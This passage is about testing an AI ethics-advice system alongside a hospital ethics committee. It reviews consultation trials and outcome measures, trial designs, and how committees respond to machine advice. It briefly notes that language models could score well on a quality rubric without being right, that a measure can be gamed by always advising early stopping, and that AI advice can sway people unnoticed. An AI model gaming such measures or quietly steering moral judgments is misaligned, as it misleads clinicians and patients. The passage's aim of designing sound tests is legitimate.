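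Consistent scoring was difficult. Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) gave 28 ethics consultants a six-session course in using the tool (*Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*). The consultants improved with practice, but only a minority matched the experts' scores at least 80 per cent of the time. They did better when they only had to separate acceptable records from unacceptable ones, and when a record was very good or very bad. A tester should therefore probably ask assessors only whether each record is acceptable, and should train them on other records first.

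"Accuracy" in that study meant agreement with the experts' scores, so the results don't show whether the experts were right about what makes a good consultation. The experts at least had published criteria, which anyone can examine and dispute.

The tool could expose weaknesses that a comparison of verdicts would miss. Suppose a system advises against transfusing Mrs Genericson and gives a polished account of autonomy, but never mentions that nobody has assessed her capacity. An assessor should give it lower marks for information and analysis, even if its verdict matches the committee's.

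A good score doesn't mean that the recommendation is right, though. The two invented committees that reached opposite conclusions about Mrs Genericson both wrote careful advice, and both might deserve a 4. Language models could probably score well easily, since the scores are based on stating the question, setting out an analysis and reaching a conclusion. The scores are best used alongside the assessors' verdicts on the disagreements, to identify advice that reaches a good conclusion for poor reasons.

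### Trials with patients

A randomised trial can show what would have happened if the staff had received different advice, which assessors can't find out by reading a file. Schneiderman and colleagues published one in 2003, *Effect of ethics consultations on nonbeneficial life-sustaining treatments in the intensive care setting*. They studied 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals, all of whom were the subject of a conflict over values, such as whether to continue aggressive treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 278 to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care.

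The two groups had similar death rates. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group had spent fewer days in treatment, according to figures that Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives:

| Average days among patients who died in hospital | Consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 |
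| In intensive care | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| On a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 |

The researchers interviewed people involved in the consultations, and 87 per cent agreed that the consultations had helped. Those interviewed were 272 doctors and nurses, 109 people speaking for patients, and only two patients.

This is better evidence than any agreement rate, but it doesn't show that the consultants gave the right advice. The trial compared having a consultation with not being offered one. The consultants explained the issues in plain terms and helped the family and staff work out where they agreed, and that may have shortened treatment whatever the consultants recommended. A system that copied only their recommendations might not shorten treatment at all.

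Fewer days in treatment is also an awkward measure of a good decision. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) defined nonbeneficial treatment as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and did not survive to discharge. That is known only afterwards. If 100 patients accept a treatment with a 40 per cent chance of saving them and 60 die, all 60 had nonbeneficial treatment by this definition, though each may have made a sensible choice. A system that always advised stopping early would score well on this measure unless the tester also counted deaths.

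Trials have hardly studied the outcomes that matter most to an ethicist. A Cochrane review, *Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, found four randomised trials up to 2018, all in intensive care. None measured moral distress, patients' involvement in decisions or their quality of life. One reported more consensus after consultation, but it had only 62 patients. In Andereck's trial, 74.8 per cent of patients and their representatives in the consultation group were satisfied with care, compared with 83.6 per cent in the control group, but the difference could be due to chance. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on consensus and satisfaction as very low. They also criticised one trial, from 2003, for reporting fewer outcomes than it measured and for having too few patients.

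The evidence is stronger on length of stay, which is easy to count but hard to interpret. A review of reviews, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, reports that ethics consultation shortened intensive care stays by about 1.2 days (interval 0.2 to 2.3) without affecting deaths. It rates this evidence as moderate to high quality.

Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, looked more widely and found 48 studies of consultation outcomes, only four of which were randomised trials. Few studies used validated measures, and researchers still disagree about what a good outcome is. Bell and colleagues think evaluation is still possible, and suggest that an outcome is easier to defend if it fits the patient's lasting values or avoids harms that patients and clinicians both want to avoid.

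A trial of a machine-learning system could measure whether treatment matched what patients had said they wanted, how much distress and uncertainty families and staff felt, how far they took part in the decision, how long treatment lasted, and how many patients died. It could also record how quickly the advice arrived, since speed may be the system's clearest advantage over a committee.

The obvious design, randomly assigning patients to receive either the committee's advice or the system's, would need many patients if the two usually agree. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases, the source of the advice can affect only one patient in ten. A benefit of three days in those cases would average 0.3 days across the trial, and detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as many patients.

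It would be more efficient to get both answers first and randomise only the cases where they differ. Randomising a case would be acceptable only if the committee considered both options defensible, so the trial would have to exclude the system's worst advice. Before using this design, the hospital would need to test the system on old cases, where a terrible answer can't hurt anyone.

### Testing the committee and the system together

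In practice, a hospital is more likely to show the system's advice to its committee than to replace the committee. It then needs to know how well the two do together, and their separate scores don't settle that. In the invented test, the committee was right in about 338 of 400 cases and the system in 350. If members stick to their decision whenever the system agrees, the combined result depends on what they do in the 40 disagreements:

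| How the committee responds to the system's advice | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Changes its decision only when the system is right | 364 (91%) |
| Always follows the system | 350 (87.5%) |
| Follows it in 20 of the 26 cases where it is right, and 10 of the 14 where it is wrong | 348 (87%) |
| Never follows the system | 338 (84.5%) |
| Changes its decision only when the system is wrong | 324 (81%) |

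The same system could therefore improve the committee's accuracy by 6.5 points or reduce it by 3.5. The last row is an extreme case, but something like it could happen if the committee resisted correct advice that seemed odd and accepted wrong advice that fitted its prejudices.

To find out whether the system's advice improves decisions, a tester can give each old case to two groups of committee members and randomly choose one group to receive the advice. Members of that group write down their own decisions before they read the advice, discuss the case and decide. The other group does the same without the advice, which shows how often discussion alone changes people's minds. Assessors then judge every case in which the decision changed, without knowing which decision came first, and the tester counts the changes for the better and for the worse.

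Asking members whether the system influenced them isn't enough. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) cites research by Krügel and colleagues suggesting that ChatGPT's advice can affect how people think about moral questions without their noticing.

The tester should also check the cases where the system and the members agree. Without a system, a doubtful member might keep arguing until the others noticed a mistake. If the system's answer supports the majority, the discussion may end sooner and the mistake may go unnoticed. The committee could then make more of these mistakes with the system than without it, even though the system never changed anyone's mind.

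In this test, members should know that the advice comes from a machine, as they would in real use. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider AI advice before revealing its source, but admit that this raises questions about manipulation. A committee also needs to know the source because the system may have weaknesses that members have learned to watch for, such as giving too little weight to refusals.

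Members who see the system's advice before forming a view may start from its answer and look for reasons to support it. A hospital that intends to show the advice first should test it that way, even if the results are better when members decide first. It should repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model or when most of the committee has changed, because either could alter how members respond to the advice.
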